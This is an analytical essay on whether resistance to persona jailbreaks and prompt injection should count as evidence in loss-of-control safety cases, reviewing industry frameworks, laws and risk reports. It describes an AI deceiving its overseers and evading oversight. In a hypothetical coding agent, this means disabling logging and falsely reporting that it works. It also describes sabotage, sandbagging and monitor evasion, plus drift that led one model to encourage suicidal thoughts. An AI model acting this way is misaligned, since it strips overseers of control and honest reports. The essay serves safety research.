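# Whether resistance to persona jailbreaks should count in loss-of-control safety cases

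## What persona jailbreaks and loss-of-control safety cases are

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and rail have long written them, and by 2024 researchers, governments and some AI developers were interested in writing them for the most capable AI models. In a loss-of-control safety case, the developer argues that its model will not cause a catastrophe by escaping human control. This argument has to make an assumption about persona jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to abandon the character its developer trained it to have and act as another with different values. The developer can count the model's resistance to these inputs as evidence of safety, or it can leave that resistance out, assume the model may already be working against the developer, and base the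 argument on monitoring and containment.

### Safety cases

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace safety cases to the energy, petrochemical and transport industries. Companies in those industries used to assure safety by following specific design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this approach gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer convinces them that it is safe.

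A safety case has four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch for an AI model, the objective is to keep the yearly probability of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. The arguments break that objective into smaller claims, and the evidence supports those claims. Evidence might include capability tests or reports from outside experts who tried to break the system. The scope sets out the conditions under which the safety case holds, such as who can use the model and which safeguards are running.

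A safety case can include resistance to jailbreaks in its scope or in its argument. Buhl and colleagues mention "a safeguard being resistant to jailbreaking" as an example of an assumption that belongs in the scope. The argument then holds only while that assumption does, and they list a new jailbreak among the events that should prompt a developer to revise the safety case. A developer could also make resistance a claim in the argument itself, where it would need its own evidence. Reviewers should check it in either place, though an assumption is easier to accept without scrutiny.

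### Loss of control, misuse and misalignment

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), uses similar wording. An incident that Fortune (2026) reported in July 2026 roughly illustrates the boundary. An OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, but OpenAI could still identify the model and control its access. A model that nobody could locate or switch off would have been a different and harder problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, describes the evidence so far as evidence about component capabilities, not as a sign that current systems can cause full loss of control.

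The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for severe loss-of-control scenarios. The system must be capable of undermining human control, it must have a propensity to do so, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. A change of persona mainly affects the propensity.

Misuse is a person deliberately using a model to do harm, such as a fraudster having it impersonate someone on a scam call. Misalignment is a model pursuing goals or taking actions that its developer did not intend and would object to. In a harmless example from the *International AI Safety Report*, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates misuse from misalignment by whether the human or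 the AI has bad intent. It also warns that the two overlap, since a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy itself outside the company.

### The assistant persona and how a model leaves it

A language model first learns to predict text of every kind, which lets it play many characters. Further training then teaches it to normally answer as one of them, a helpful and harmless assistant known as the assistant persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this persona in three openly available models and concluded that training "only loosely tethers" a model to it.

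Persona substitution is input that gets a model to act as a different character with different values. For example, a user tells a model that it is an outlaw with contempt for rules, and the model then answers as the outlaw would and acts on the outlaw's priorities. Assigning a role is not enough. When Lu and colleagues told their models to be a lawyer or a researcher, the models typically took the part but still described themselves as language models, and nothing suggests that their values changed. A persona jailbreak is a persona substitution that defeats the model's safeguards.

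Persona drift occurs when a model departs from its assistant persona in a long or unusual context, with no attacker involved. In one conversation that Lu and colleagues recorded, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B talked with a simulated user in emotional distress. Over successive turns, the model moved away from the assistant persona, though nobody had asked it to adopt another, and ended up encouraging the user's suicidal thoughts.

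An agent is a model that can take actions, such as sending email or running code. In a prompt injection, instructions are hidden in material an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its operator. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) describes an everyday case in which a user asks an agent to find an email from a travel coordinator and copy the flight's arrival time into a note. The email contains the arrival time, but its footer also contains an instruction to forward the note to an outside address. The agent prepares the forwarding message and never updates the note. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) attributes prompt injection failures to the system's inability to keep a stable ranking of whose instructions take priority, and treats the injected text as only the trigger.

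An agent that resists every jailbreak may still be vulnerable to other kinds of attack. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which a user asks for something the agent should refuse in every context, from attacks in which a user tries to get the agent to do something that is permissible in itself but against its operator's orders.

Control measures are monitoring, access limits and containment meant to prevent harm even if the model tries to cause it. For example, a company might run an agent on machines with no internet connection and claim that the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) will stay on the company's servers whatever the agent attempts.

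### Four kinds of safety argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make into four categories and illustrates them with reasons a robber would not steal a diamond. The last column of the table adds what each argument assumes about character.

| Argument | What the developer claims | Why the diamond is safe | Premise about character |
|---|---|---|---|
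| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | The robber is an infant | None |
| Control | The model could not cause one, given the control measures | The robber is in jail | None about the model itself; often one about a second model that watches it |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause one but will not, because it robustly behaves as intended | The robber does not steal | The central premise |
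| Deference | Credible AI advisers say that the model is safe | The head of the security firm says so | One about the advisers |

These categories match the three conditions for loss of control fairly well. An inability argument is that the model lacks the capability, a control argument is that it lacks the opportunity, and a trustworthiness argument is that it lacks the propensity. Resistance to persona jailbreaks therefore belongs in a trustworthiness argument, and Clymer and colleagues list robustness to jailbreaks as one claim such an argument could include. The developer has to show that the model behaved well wherever testers could reliably judge its behavior, and that it will keep behaving well in use.

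The hard step in the argument is showing that a model that behaves well in testing will also behave well in use. Clymer and colleagues describe models that might pass the tests and fail afterwards. These include "pushovers", which behave well when people put little effort into jailbreaking them but badly when people put in a lot, and "drifters", whose preferences shift gradually over long periods of running. Persona substitution is a pushover's failure and persona drift is a drifter's, so either could make a model behave worse in use than it did in testing.

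A control argument doesn't need any claim about the character of the model being monitored. The developer assumes that some users and some models are pursuing their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe, and argues that the strategy would fail. But if another model does the monitoring, that model's character matters. Clymer and colleagues note that the developer must then justify the monitor's reliability with a trustworthiness argument, and that one jailbreak might affect both the agent and its monitors. A safety case that gives no credit to the agent's robustness may therefore still depend on the monitor's.

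Inability arguments are the easiest to make today, but they get weaker as models improve. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which applies the same categories to models that manipulate people, predicts that inability and control arguments will both fail for sufficiently advanced systems, because both require the system's capabilities to stay below some threshold. Safety cases would then have to rely on trustworthiness arguments. Clymer and colleagues expect a similar progression and think a conservative trustworthiness argument for an advanced system will probably require fundamental research advances.

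### A coding agent that changes character

Suppose an AI company uses a coding agent to write and test code for its next model. The agent reads internal repositories and outside documentation, and can start jobs on the company's computers. It then begins to act as a character who believes people have no right to monitor or correct AI systems. It turns off logging for a training job and tells its user that the logging works.

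The model might have taken on that character because an employee told it to. The *International AI Safety Report* suggests that someone might direct a system against human control out of malice, because they believe less human control would be good, or because they are so attached to AI systems that they want to free them from restrictions. Curiosity could be another reason.

It might have got there by injection, if an outsider planted text in a software library's documentation and the agent read it while fixing a bug. The employee wanted the bug fixed and doesn't know about the text.

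The agent might also have drifted out of its assistant persona during a long, strange session, even though nobody asked for the new character or planted anything. Lu and colleagues' findings suggest this is less likely for a coding agent than for a chatbot. Coding and other bounded tasks kept their models in persona, while emotional disclosures and requests to reflect on the model's own workings moved them out of it. It is less clear whether this applies to an agent whose daily work is building its own successor. Persona drift also does not explain every failure in a long session. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports on agents that overstepped their limits during legitimate tasks after the software had compressed their working context and dropped the stated limits. Restoring the limits removed the failures, which suggests that the cause was lost instructions and not a new character.

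The request looks like misuse and the drift looks like misalignment. The injection fits neither label well, because the malicious human is an outsider and the user is innocent. Google DeepMind's paper defines misuse as harm that *a user* intentionally uses the system to cause, and the outsider is not a user in any ordinary sense. But the paper also calls its definition similar to an older one of "malicious use", which includes anyone who compromises an AI system to undermine someone else's security, as the outsider does.

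A persona jailbreak can also have effects that the person behind it did not intend. If the outsider only wanted a password, or the employee was only playing, then nobody planned for the agent to turn off the logging. The action is still misalignment by definition, even though a person set it in motion, because the developer did not intend it and would object to it. The routes can also combine. Lu and colleagues found that pushing a model's internal state slightly away from the assistant persona made it more likely to take on other characters fully. An agent that has drifted a little may therefore follow planted text that it would otherwise have ignored.

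The agent's later actions may be identical in every case, so an investigator who sees only the disabled logging and the false report cannot tell which route led to them. A full record of what the agent read might settle the question, if someone recognises that the passage was planted.

The sorting affects which safeguards a developer chooses. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* has no separate category for loss of control. It divides such cases among its other categories according to the countermeasures they need, on the expectation that defending against people who deliberately cause loss of control will resemble defending against terrorists who want help with weapons. A developer that classifies the coding agent's case as misuse will look to safeguards against malicious users, which would do nothing about an agent that drifted.

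### What credit resistance could earn

On one view, resistance to persona substitution and prompt injection is evidence of safety and belongs in a loss-of-control safety case. The coding agent can cause a catastrophe only if it first turns against its developer, and a change of character is one way that can happen. If skilled testers have tried hard to cause such a change and have seldom succeeded, the agent will turn against its developer less often in use, and the developer may lower its estimate of the risk. Someone can hold this view without thinking the resistance is perfect or giving up control measures.

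The opposing view gives resistance to persona jailbreaks no credit. It starts from the compromised-model assumption, which is that the model may act against its developer, whatever the cause. The developer assumes the coding agent is hostile, asks what it could do with the access it has, and argues that the control measures would stop it. The motive is that testers try a limited number of inputs with limited effort, while people outside may try more inputs and try harder. Those who take this view can still want a robust model, for instance to prevent misuse. They leave robustness out of the loss-of-control argument, and they don't need to know whether a request, an injection or drift turned the agent hostile.

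An intermediate position counts only resistance to drift. Drift involves no adversary who adapts to the tests, so a developer can try to test the agent under the conditions it will meet at work. Clymer and colleagues suggest lengthening the time a system runs in small steps, so that a rising rate of bad behaviour shows up early. A developer cannot control in this way how much effort outsiders will put into an attack. For the coding agent, the developer could claim that long sessions rarely change its character, but would have to assume that a determined employee or a planted text will change it. Of the three positions, only this one requires the developer to distinguish drift from the other routes.

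## How safety frameworks and laws place jailbreak robustness

AI companies publish safety frameworks that name the severe risks they track and the safeguards a model must have before release. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish one, and companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to writing one. These texts mostly treat jailbreak resistance as a safeguard against misuse. Most also call for measures against loss of control, but they usually let the developer decide whether its safety argument depends on the model keeping its trained character.

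### OpenAI's two lists of safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) separates misuse from misalignment. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity capabilities, and the ability to speed up AI research. A model that reaches the High threshold in one of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. OpenAI considers separate safeguards for a malicious user who uses the model to cause severe harm and for a misaligned model that causes the harm autonomously.

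Jailbreak robustness is on the malicious-user list. The claim is that users cannot get the dangerous capability out of the model, for instance because it refuses harmful tasks and jailbreaks don't overcome the refusals. As evidence, OpenAI suggests red-teaming (having people or automated systems attack the model to find its weaknesses) and reporting attackers' success for a given amount of resources. It also suggests counting the jailbreaks found in earlier deployments and running public bounties. The list's other claims are that monitoring will catch misuse in time and that the people with access are trustworthy.

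The misaligned-model list has five claims. The last column of the table adds whether each claim would still hold if the model's character changed.

| Claim | What OpenAI would argue | Does it survive a change of character? |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of autonomous capability | The model cannot carry out the harmful task on its own | Yes |
| Value alignment | The model consistently applies human values, even in new settings | No |
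| Instruction alignment | The model follows user and system instructions, and these rule out severe harm | No |
| System oversight | People and AI monitors detect harmful actions and prevent them | Yes, if the monitors keep working |
| System architecture | The model lacks the access it would need to cause the harm | Yes |

OpenAI asks for one or more of these claims to address every plausible known route to severe harm. A developer could therefore argue entirely from the model's values or entirely from its lack of access, which means the framework accommodates both main positions on persona jailbreaks.

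The suggested evidence differs in the same way. For value alignment, red-teamers would build environments and write adversarial requests to find the limits of the model's values. A test of persona substitution would fit here, and OpenAI says that harmful actions in such tests would be evidence of misalignment. It does not say how much a developer may conclude when the model passes. For oversight, red-teamers may train an agent to be as adversarial as they like, or pretend to be the agent themselves, and the monitors should still catch it. That test assumes the model is compromised, so the model's resistance to jailbreaks does not affect the result.

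Two sentences in the framework's appendix complicate the division. OpenAI introduces the misaligned-model list by saying that a model might cause severe harm autonomously because of misalignment or "subversion by an adversary". This covers the coding agent that reads a planted instruction in a software library's documentation, even though the list's heading mentions only misalignment. The framework never names prompt injection. It comes closest under instruction alignment, where one possible safeguard is an instruction hierarchy, which ranks whose instructions take priority. An agent that followed the ranking would treat the planted text as information and not obey it. The ranking would help less against an employee who tells the agent to play a character hostile to oversight, because the employee is a legitimate user. The agent would have to refuse because of its values or because its system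 instructions forbid the behavior.

The other sentence allows the robustness claim from the malicious-user list to "complement" the misalignment claims. This gives jailbreak resistance an explicit role against a misaligned model, but OpenAI's reason is only that such safeguards limit what a misaligned model can do with its own capabilities or another model's. For example, if the coding agent is already hostile and asks a second model to help it attack a server, a second model that is hard to jailbreak may refuse. To count resistance in a loss-of-control safety case, someone would need to argue instead that it makes the coding agent less likely to become hostile, which OpenAI does not argue.

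The framework also doesn't require misalignment safeguards for every powerful model. A model with High cybersecurity capability needs them before large-scale internal deployment, because a model that could get past OpenAI's own safeguards might compromise the company's ability to manage all its other risks. The corresponding entry for High self-improvement capability requires only security controls. The coding agent, which helps build the company's next model, seems to fall under the self-improvement entry. It might still need a report on misalignment safeguards under a separate provision about models that can carry out long harmful plans without human direction.

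AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal deployment but called the framework "totally inadequate" on misalignment risks. One complaint was that the sections on safeguards generally don't address the level of assurance. That complaint is fair for the robustness claim, where OpenAI names sensible things to measure, such as how much effort an attacker needs, but sets no numerical threshold.

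### What OpenAI has changed since

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. One of OpenAI's models, Astra, had come close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version, so the two lists from April 2025 are still the ones to use.

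OpenAI has published some guidance in the meantime. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, though the company calls that "an aspirational north star". It says it is working on a framework to codify these practices.

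OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) is more direct about how far the company relies on a model's trained behavior. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on containment. Alignment and system-level controls become increasingly important once employees or customers start using the model and it has broader access. This order is practical because an agent that cannot access anything is safe but not very useful.

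This relies more on trained character at the stage when other people have the most opportunity to change it. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access, so outsiders have few ways to show them text during training, but a deployed agent reads outside documents and takes requests from people the company doesn't know. If the safety argument relies more on alignment in deployment, the developer needs to know how well that alignment withstands persona substitution and prompt injection. Alongside alignment, OpenAI now monitors frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools, and it uses several layers of protection so that a failure in one need not lead to harm.

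The company has also started to take measurements that fall under both lists. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three approaches to measuring alignment, one of which uses AI agents to provoke misaligned behavior in a model. OpenAI's tests for alignment failures include whether an agent carries out unauthorized requests from other agents. This is close to prompt injection, because in both cases the agent acts on an instruction from a source with no authority to give it. So OpenAI already treats some kinds of resistance to outside instructions as evidence about alignment, though its published framework has no separate place for them. *How we measure alignment* also warns that nobody can test a model in every environment it might encounter, and that how well the results carry over to unfamiliar situations is still a central research question.

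### Loss of control in the Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI wrote a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer framework has a lower bar for severe harm, which includes a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Preparedness Framework's bar is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer framework also has a category for loss of control, which the older one lacks.

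OpenAI defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It includes "evading the controls of a model developer or user", as well as autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition does not depend on what caused the behavior. When the coding agent turns off logging and lies about it, it evades the developer's controls, whether an employee told it to, an outsider planted the instruction, or it drifted during a long session. The employee's case counts because evading either the developer's or the user's controls is enough, even if the agent is doing what its user wants.

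OpenAI's framework then says that such risks "may emerge" from misalignment with human intent or values, deception, and self-improvement, all of which concern the model itself. That wording doesn't exclude an outside attacker, but someone who used the list as a checklist would probably not think to test for prompt injection.

OpenAI then sorts models into three tiers:

- At Tier 1, a model can reliably complete complex tasks with many steps but falls short of expert humans. It deceives only in narrow scenarios where someone has prompted it heavily.
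- At Tier 2, a model has roughly the impact of an expert on complex, sustained work. It can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods.
- At Tier 3, a model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and can work alone for long periods. Monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

Apart from the parts about self-improvement, OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory and says they may change substantially.

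The tiers describe what a model can do, including when someone tells it to deceive. Two models with the same abilities belong in the same tier even if only one of them can be talked out of its assistant persona, so jailbreak resistance cannot lower a model's tier. This makes sense for a measure of danger, since an evaluator wants to know what would happen if the model turned hostile. The document doesn't mention jailbreaks or prompt injection anywhere, including under loss of control.

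Resistance could still count at a later step. After assigning a tier, OpenAI considers the safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It documents its justification, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. If the justification relied on trained character, those conditions would have to include a new persona jailbreak. OpenAI's examples of reasons to update a model's report are a material change in capabilities, riskier uses or integrations, and a serious incident. They don't include a new jailbreak, though it would fall under OpenAI's general rule of revisiting a report when something has materially undermined the basis for accepting the risk.

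### The EU Code and California's law

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code, published in July 2025, is the clearest legal text on attacks. Signatories commit to safety mitigations that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks (further training meant to strip out safe behavior). The commitment applies to mitigations for systemic risks in general, so it covers loss of control as well as misuse. Loss of control is one of the four systemic risks that every signatory must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation.

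This part of the Code requires the mitigation to be robust, but not necessarily the model. If a developer argues that its coding agent is safe because of its trained values, those values are the mitigation, and the developer has to show that they withstand jailbreaks. If it argues instead that the agent's access is too limited for it to do serious damage, the access limits are the mitigation, and they have to hold against whatever an attacker or a hostile model might try. A developer making the second argument could meet this requirement with an agent that is easy to jailbreak, as long as the argument never relies on the agent's values.

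Elsewhere the Code is closer to the compromised-model assumption. Its security provisions treat the model as a possible insider threat that might copy itself out of the company or sabotage the company's work. A developer that follows those provisions has to prepare for a hostile model however well the model behaved in testing. The Code also lists a model's propensities, such as misalignment with human intent, and its vulnerability to attackers who remove its guardrails as separate sources of risk that a signatory should consider. This suggests that an assessment of loss of control should look at whether someone could make the model hostile as well as at how it behaves when nobody interferes.

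SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, has no comparable robustness requirement. It does not specify which safeguards a developer should use or which attacks they should withstand. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model evades the control of its developer or user, and OpenAI took its own wording from this definition. A developer's framework must explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight.

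California's law has more specific rules on reporting incidents. Developers must report, among other things, a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The coding agent's false report about its logging might qualify if the danger were great enough. The definition does not exempt an agent that behaved this way because of a planted instruction. The law therefore addresses the result of a persona jailbreak but not how easily one could happen.

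### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Anthropic used to set a separate standard for each kind of risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy defined capability levels and the mitigations each required, and committed the company to pausing if it could not put them in place in time. In the 2025 versions, a model that could seriously help with chemical or biological weapons needed safeguards robust to persistent attempts at misuse. For a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, the company would make an affirmative case about the risks from misaligned goals. The policy therefore explicitly required jailbreak resistance for misuse risks, but did not specify what the case about misalignment had to contain.

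Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), released in February 2026, substantially changed the policy's structure. The current version, 3.4, has been in effect since July. It is built around recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap with the company's own goals, and Risk Reports, with provisions for outside experts to review the reports. The case about misalignment now belongs in the Risk Reports, so how much it relies on trained character can vary between reports.

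Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a February 2026 goal to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would match or exceed the combined abilities of the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. The company explained that it might one day need to prevent misuse by attackers too sophisticated for its existing tests to simulate, including state-sponsored teams. It completed the goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September on its biological weapons classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers.

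The result is evidence about misuse, and not much of it applies to loss of control. There is no reason to expect a classifier that recognizes questions about pathogens to react when a coding agent turns off logging. The method might transfer better. If an automated system can find more ways past a classifier than hundreds of people can, a developer could perhaps use a similar system to test the agent's character, although that was not part of Anthropic's goal.

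Companies revise their safety frameworks often (Anthropic went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in under five months). The Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta frameworks described here date from 2025 and may have changed since.

Version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) sets separate capability levels for misuse and misalignment. The company tests how well its safeguards withstand attackers as part of its response to misuse. Its approach to misalignment, which it calls exploratory, centers on instrumental reasoning, a model's ability to work out intermediate steps, such as avoiding oversight, that would help it reach a further goal. When a model could use this ability to undermine human control, the company proposes automated monitoring of its reasoning. Like OpenAI's tiers, these levels depend on a model's abilities, and the framework makes no allowance for a stable character.

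xAI took a different approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. For malicious use, it set a limit of fewer than one in 20 restricted requests answered. For loss of control, it required a model to lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to say things they don't believe. This criterion measures how a model behaves, and so it presumes that the model in use will have the same character as the model in the test. It is also a weak one, because a model could lie in 49 percent of the cases and pass.

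Meta's first framework, from February 2025, covered catastrophic outcomes from cyber attacks and from chemical and biological weapons. It had no loss-of-control category, so the question of how to count persona jailbreaks in one did not arise.

### Dividing harm by intent

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical AGI safety bases the division that most of these frameworks make on whether the human or the model has bad intent. It counts harm as misalignment only if the model causes it knowingly, and classifies harm that a model causes without realizing it as a mistake.

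The planted text is harder to classify. Suppose the coding agent takes it for an instruction from its operator and believes that turning off the logging is part of the job. Only the outsider intends harm. This seems closest to misuse, though the outsider is not the model's user and the agent's action also looks like a mistake.

Now suppose the planted text has persuaded the agent to act as a character who rejects human oversight. The agent turns off the logging because the character wants it off, then lies about it. If a language model can knowingly do anything, this agent is knowingly acting against its developer, so the case counts as misalignment. But the outsider's intent and the text's place in the documentation haven't changed. The classification now depends on the agent's internal state, which an investigator may not be able to determine.

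Dividing cases by intent is still useful when only the user or only the model has bad intent. A fraudster with an obedient model calls for different safeguards from a scheming model with an innocent user. In a persona jailbreak, the bad intent can start with a person and end up in the model, so the case can be both misuse and misalignment. If a developer assigns each case to one team or one list of safeguards, two teams could each expect the other to handle it. The same paper recommends a partial remedy, a second line of defense that limits harm even if the model is misaligned. The developer can justify that defense without first deciding whose intent was to blame.

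### Safeguards that serve both risks

In a report on its members' emerging practices, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, groups safeguards by how they work. One category, behavioral alignment, includes training a model both to refuse harmful requests and to keep appropriate goals when it acts autonomously. The report lists jailbreaks as a limitation of the whole category. On this view, a successful jailbreak counts against the model's trained behavior in general, whereas OpenAI's framework treats it mainly as a weakness against malicious users.

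The Frontier Model Forum also says that developers can apply detection methods to both misuse and misalignment. Its example is AlignmentCheck, a Meta tool that checks an agent's written reasoning for signs that a prompt injection has diverted the agent from its user's request. The Forum describes the injection as "misaligning" the agent's behavior, so in this case an attacker causes the misalignment. A developer using such a tool can respond without first deciding whether to classify the problem as misuse or misalignment.

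One detector may not work for both misuse and loss of control, even if the same method applies to both. Someone still has to specify what the detector should flag, and a request for weapons advice looks very different from a false report about logging. Relying on the same detector for both is also risky, because an attack that defeats it would weaken both safety cases.

The Frontier Model Forum comes close to giving trained character explicit credit when it says that models with stronger behavioral alignment might need fewer access restrictions. A developer could make this trade between safeguards for loss of control as easily as for misuse. But if a company gives its coding agent more access because the agent has resisted every persona jailbreak so far, the first jailbreak that succeeds can do more damage. The Forum also says in its report that restrictions on what a model can do are especially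 relevant to misalignment, because they limit the harm even if other safeguards fail. A developer that relaxes those restrictions because the model behaves well gives up some of that protection.

The right size for the trade would depend on numbers that, according to the Forum, developers and outside researchers have begun to estimate. They combine data on how much effort it takes to defeat a safeguard with expert estimates of how many adversaries there are and how hard they would try. Many developers also give their testers at least as much access as they expect a real adversary to have, to keep the estimates conservative. Such estimates suit persona substitution and prompt injection, where an attacker's effort can be guessed at, but not persona drift, which needs data on how the model behaves over long sessions.

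### The texts compared

In the last column of the table, "no" means a developer could meet the requirement without assuming that the model keeps its trained character.

| Text | Where attacks on the model's behavior appear | What it asks for against misalignment or loss of control | Does that presume the trained character? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Jailbreaks under malicious users; "subversion by an adversary" under misaligned models; prompt injection not named | One or more of five claims for each known route to severe harm, for certain capabilities and deployments | Only if the developer chooses value or instruction alignment |
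| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Neither jailbreaks nor prompt injection named | Capability tiers, mostly exploratory, then a documented judgment about remaining risk | No for the tiers; open for the judgment |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Jailbreaks in a Roadmap goal about misuse, now completed | Risk Reports, with provisions for external review | Depends on the argument in each report |
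| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) | Resistance to attackers under misuse | Monitoring once a model's reasoning could undermine human control | No |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | A limit on restricted requests answered, under malicious use | A lying rate below one half on a benchmark | Yes |
| Meta, first Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Misuse only | No category for it | Does not arise |
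| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter (July 2025) | Jailbreaks as an example of pressure that mitigations for any systemic risk must withstand | Assessment and robust mitigations, plus security against the model as an insider | Only if trained character is one of the mitigations |
| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | Neither jailbreaks nor prompt injection named | A published account of how the developer manages the risk, and reports of serious incidents | No |
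| Frontier Model Forum report | Jailbreaks as a limit of behavioral alignment; prompt injection as a cause of misaligned behavior | Nothing binding; it describes layered safeguards | Partly, where better alignment permits fewer restrictions |

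## How published misalignment risk reports treat persona failures

Anthropic's policy leaves the argument about misalignment to the company's published reports, so those reports show how much the company relies on its models' trained character. The first was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic published a *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6 and a *Risk Report* on the company as a whole. Its *Alignment Risk Update* assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April, and a second company-wide report came out on August 14.

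| Report | Main models | Rating for misalignment | Harm that people intend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot (October 2025) | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible | Left out where it plays a central role |
| Sabotage Risk Report (February 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Left out where it plays a central role |
| Risk Report (February 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | In separate chapters on weapons |
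| Alignment Risk Update (April 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Misuse left out; poisoned training data included |
| Risk Report (August 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model | Low | Deliberately engineered misalignment rated low and set aside |

The ratings are not based on numerical estimates. In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) said it did not understand the routes to harm well enough to agree on a precise probability.

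### The pilot report

Anthropic wrote the pilot as practice for the affirmative case about misaligned goals. Its policy would require that case once a model crossed a capability threshold, which Opus 4 had not done. Bowman and colleagues knew of no complete document of this kind from any other frontier developer. They called theirs a risk report rather than a safety case because they described the risk as they saw it and did not argue that it fell below an agreed limit.

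The pilot covers sabotage, meaning misaligned actions by the model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might plant a hidden weakness in code for a future misaligned model to use, or deliberately do poor work on safety research. Anthropic expected loss of control to happen through sabotage, so a loss-of-control safety case could reuse much of the pilot's argument.

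Anthropic's misalignment risk report excludes threats in which "intentional harmful actions by humans play a central role". A coding agent that drifts into a hostile character during a long session is within scope because nobody intended it, but an employee who asks for such a character to do damage is out of scope. The case is harder to classify if an outsider plants text only to get a password and the agent then turns hostile, because the outsider may not have played the central role in what the agent did next.

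The argument made three claims. The first was that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. The second was that it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when prompted to. The third was that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable across interactions. Only the third claim is about character. A jailbreak that gave Opus 4 a new persona would not make it better at long tasks or at concealment.

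One of the tests behind the second claim supports this reading. In SHADE-Arena, researchers gave a model an ordinary task along with a harmful side task that it had to complete without getting caught. When Opus 4 used its extended reasoning, it could not avoid mentioning the side task, which made it easy to catch. Because the researchers supplied the harmful goal, the result applies to a model that someone has turned hostile as well as to one with bad goals of its own. But Anthropic was not highly confident that these tests had drawn out the model's full ability, and thought better prompting might noticeably improve its results.

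In the pilot, Anthropic lists Opus 4's susceptibility to prompt injection and to a simple, well-known jailbreak among the model's visible failures, alongside arithmetic slips and invented software functions. It says these failures put a "rough intuitive bound" on how complex a plan the model could carry out. On this reasoning, the model's vulnerability counts slightly in favor of safety, because a model that is easily diverted would struggle to complete a long secret plan.

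That inference seems reasonable for a plan the model came up with itself. It is much weaker for a hijacked agent, since the injection that interrupts the agent's own plan can also give it a new one, and falling for the injection doesn't show that the agent would carry out the new plan badly. The inference also weakens as robustness improves. If a later model resists every persona jailbreak, the developer has better evidence about its character but has lost one piece of evidence that it is incapable. A safety case that counts the resistance should account for both effects.

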